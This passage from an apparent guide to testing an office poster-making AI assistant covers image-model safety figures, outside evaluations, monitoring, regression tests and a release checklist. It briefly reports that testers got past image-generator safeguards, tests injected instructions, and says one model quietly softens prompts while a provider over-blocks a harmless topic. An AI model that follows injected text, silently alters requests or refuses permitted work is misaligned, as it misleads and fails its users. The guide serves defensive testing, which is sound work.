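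The 1.64% for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the 0.9% that OpenAI's April figures imply for instant mode, but the April figures count generated images, while the September ones count prompts by their final outcome. Differences in the prompts, the grader or the safeguards could also explain the gap, so it doesn't mean that the product became less safe. Only the comparison within the September test holds these conditions reasonably constant.

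The safety figures given here for the next version, Images 2.6, come secondhand from the Arabic news site Arab48. Its article *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 3,077 difficult prompts and found that its safeguards missed unsafe output for 1.72% of them (about 53) with Sunburst and 2.14% (about 66) with Flare.

Both figures are higher than those published for Images 2.5, but Arab48 reports that OpenAI compared the versions and found no statistically significant overall differences from the earlier models. Comparing September's 1.09% with November's 1.72% would suggest a decline that OpenAI's direct comparison didn't establish.

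Images 2.6 can also make animated GIFs. A violation can come from the movement or the order of the frames even if every frame is harmless alone. Arab48 reports that OpenAI added safeguards for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but acknowledged that such violations remain hard to detect. An inspector that examines frames one at a time can't detect them. The poster doesn't need animation, so the gateway should accept only still images.

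### What independent evaluations add

Outside researchers can give several companies' models the same prompts, which developers rarely do in their own reports. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety benchmark. Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 40%, and both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

XSafeAI also found that the two systems failed differently. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter prompts so that the pictures came out milder, while Seedream tended either to block a request or to produce a highly offensive picture once a prompt got past its filters. An office choosing between them should therefore look for lost meaning when testing Nano Banana Pro and concentrate on the image-layer check when testing Seedream.

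The 52% can't be compared with OpenAI's results, in which about 99% of prompts ended without an unsafe picture reaching the user, because the two evaluations used different prompts, judges and definitions. A developer can also see which of its own checks blocked a request, whereas outsiders often have to infer this from the response. Neither evaluation covers private calendars, hostile lecture pages or the office's gateway.

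Outsiders can also try prompts that a developer's fixed test set omits. Mindgard, for example, tested ChatGPT with a variation on a joke prompt that people were sharing online, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). The UK's AI Safety Institute found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it tested, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*. The office therefore has reason to ask a colleague who didn't build the assistant to spend a day trying to break it.

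### Monitoring after release

Testing before release can't reliably find very rare failures. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would produce 4,000 bad pictures a week, yet a test of 3,000 prompts would almost certainly miss the problem. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that it expanded its monitoring during and after use, and began to evaluate how harm occurs in the product instead of only matching content to a list of categories.

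The office makes at most 20 posters a day, so it needs much less. The imaginary employee can stay in the system and order one poster every morning. An administrator gets an alert if one of the employee's markers appears in the wrong place. This test still works when the provider changes something without telling its customers.

The application should also count blocks, failed inspections, missing files and wrong topics. Suppose it normally makes 100 posters a week and the provider blocks 2% of them. Six or more blocks would occur by chance in only about one week in 60, so an alert at six would cause few false alarms. It might still miss a problem that affects one topic, so the administrator should also check blocks by topic once a month.

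Adding a result code to each record in the application's existing logs is enough for most of these counts. Employees should also have a button for reporting a bad poster, because automatic counts won't capture problems such as a speaker disliking how the photograph was cropped.

### Regression tests after a component changes

A regression test repeats earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that worked. The components of a hosted assistant can change often. OpenAI updated two chat models on October 7, and the safety report for that update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes sections on prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI lists another update to Luna on October 29 and Images 2.6 six days later. An assistant that used Luna as its calling model and OpenAI's latest image generator would have changed three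 times in four weeks.

| Component that changed | Tests to repeat before release |
| --- | --- |
| Calling model or its instructions | Meaning, markers, injections, missing inputs and over-refusal |
| Page reader | Topics, injections and missing inputs |
| Image generator | Three backgrounds for every topic, harmful output and the picture inspector |
| Gateway, keys or tokens | Every access route, spending limits and markers |
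| Safety policy or picture inspector | Harmful output and over-refusal together |

After every change, the office should also run one complete poster job as a test, since changing a component can affect parts of the system that the table doesn't list for it. Where the provider allows it, the office should name an exact model version in its settings and keep the previous version available until the tests pass.

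The office should give the old and new versions the same inputs so that it can compare them with the McNemar test. If the old version fails on six of 100 requests and the new one fails on those six plus two others, then $b=0$, $c=2$ and $p=0.5$. The result isn't statistically significant, but the office should still examine the two new failures. If one of them leaked an appointment, the high $p$ value doesn't justify releasing the update.

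Each failure found in use should become a new test. Developers will gradually adjust the assistant to pass the tests they know, so someone else should keep about a fifth of the test requests private and replace them a few times a year.

### A release checklist for the poster assistant

Suppose the first complete trial gives the following results, which are invented to show how the office would apply its criteria.

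| Check | Trial result | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserved meaning | 96 of 100 posters keep every constraint | Pass, and add the four failures to the regression tests |
| Private data | One marker from 300 jobs appears in an error log | Stop, remove the field from the log and repeat all 300 jobs |
| Injected instructions | No extra actions, but nine wrong topics in 300 jobs | Pass at 3%, because the employee sees every draft |
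| Missing inputs | The assistant stops every time, but one message doesn't name the damaged logo | Stop until the message is fixed |
| Harmful output | No forbidden poster in 300 attempts | Pass, with a possible rate of up to 1.0% on similar requests |
| Over-refusal | The provider blocks all three backgrounds for war surgery but none of the sensitive titles | Remove that topic until a new description works |
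| Access routes | An old slide-making script still has the provider's key | Stop, replace the key and repeat the route tests |

Before employees get access, the administrator should also confirm these points:

- The gateway rejects the `max` quality setting, animations and any field it doesn't recognize.
- The application doesn't display partial pictures.
- The provider's own spending limit blocks requests instead of only sending a warning.
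- The previous version can be restored within an hour.
- A named person receives the alerts, and someone else covers holidays.

With these results, the office can't release the assistant yet. The leaked marker matters more than the 299 clean jobs, because the error log will record private text whenever the same error occurs. The old script is just as serious, since it can send the provider any prompt. The office must fix both problems and the message about the logo, then repeat the tests. If they pass, it can give the assistant to five employees for two weeks, with the war surgery topic excluded.
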